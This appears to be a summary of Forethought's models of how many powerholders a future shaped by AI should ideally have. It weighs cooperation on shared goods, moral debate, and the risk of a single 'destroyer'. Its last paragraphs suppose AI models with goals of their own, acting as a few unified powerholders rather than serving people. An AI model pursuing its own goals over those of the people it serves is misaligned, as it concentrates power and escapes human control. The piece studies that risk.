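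A second model concerns things that everyone values a little. Suppose each powerholder values a unit spent on some shared good at a thousandth of a unit spent on a personal goal. Nobody will fund the shared good alone, but if more than 1,000 powerholders agree to contribute one unit each, they all get back more value than they gave up. The less they value the shared good, the more powerholders are needed for the agreement to benefit them. Forethought expects the benefits of extra powerholders to continue up to about a million.

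Disagreement may also improve the powerholders' own values. A lone dictator can surround himself with flatterers, while ten or a hundred equals have to hear each other's objections. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from the first hundred or so powerholders. A larger group may help by including someone who takes rare moral ideas seriously enough to develop them.

The main drawback of having more powerholders in these models is the risk that one is a "destroyer", who would ruin the future for everyone. If one person in a million is a destroyer, the chance of having at least one is about 1% with 10,000 powerholders and 63% with a million. With Forethought's guesses about how common destroyers are, the best number of powerholders in the first model falls to about 10,000. The risk matters only if a single actor can ruin the future, which Forethought considers fairly unlikely.

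Forethought stresses that the results are very sensitive to guesses like these. The models also leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it, both of which are reasons to spread power more widely. Forethought's best guess is that the ideal number is higher than the models suggest.

AI systems might differ from each other much less than these human powerholders do. If ten models had goals of their own, a million copies of them would amount to about ten powerholders. If each model had the same one-in-10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva or a rival, the expected value would be about 0.1% of the maximum. Developers could raise the odds by training for good values, but if they all use similar methods, the training may succeed or fail for all their models together.

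A million copies that each act faithfully for a different person could preserve most of the diversity that the models assume. The number of powerholders would then depend on how many people had an agent that followed their instructions, and on how much that agent could do for them.
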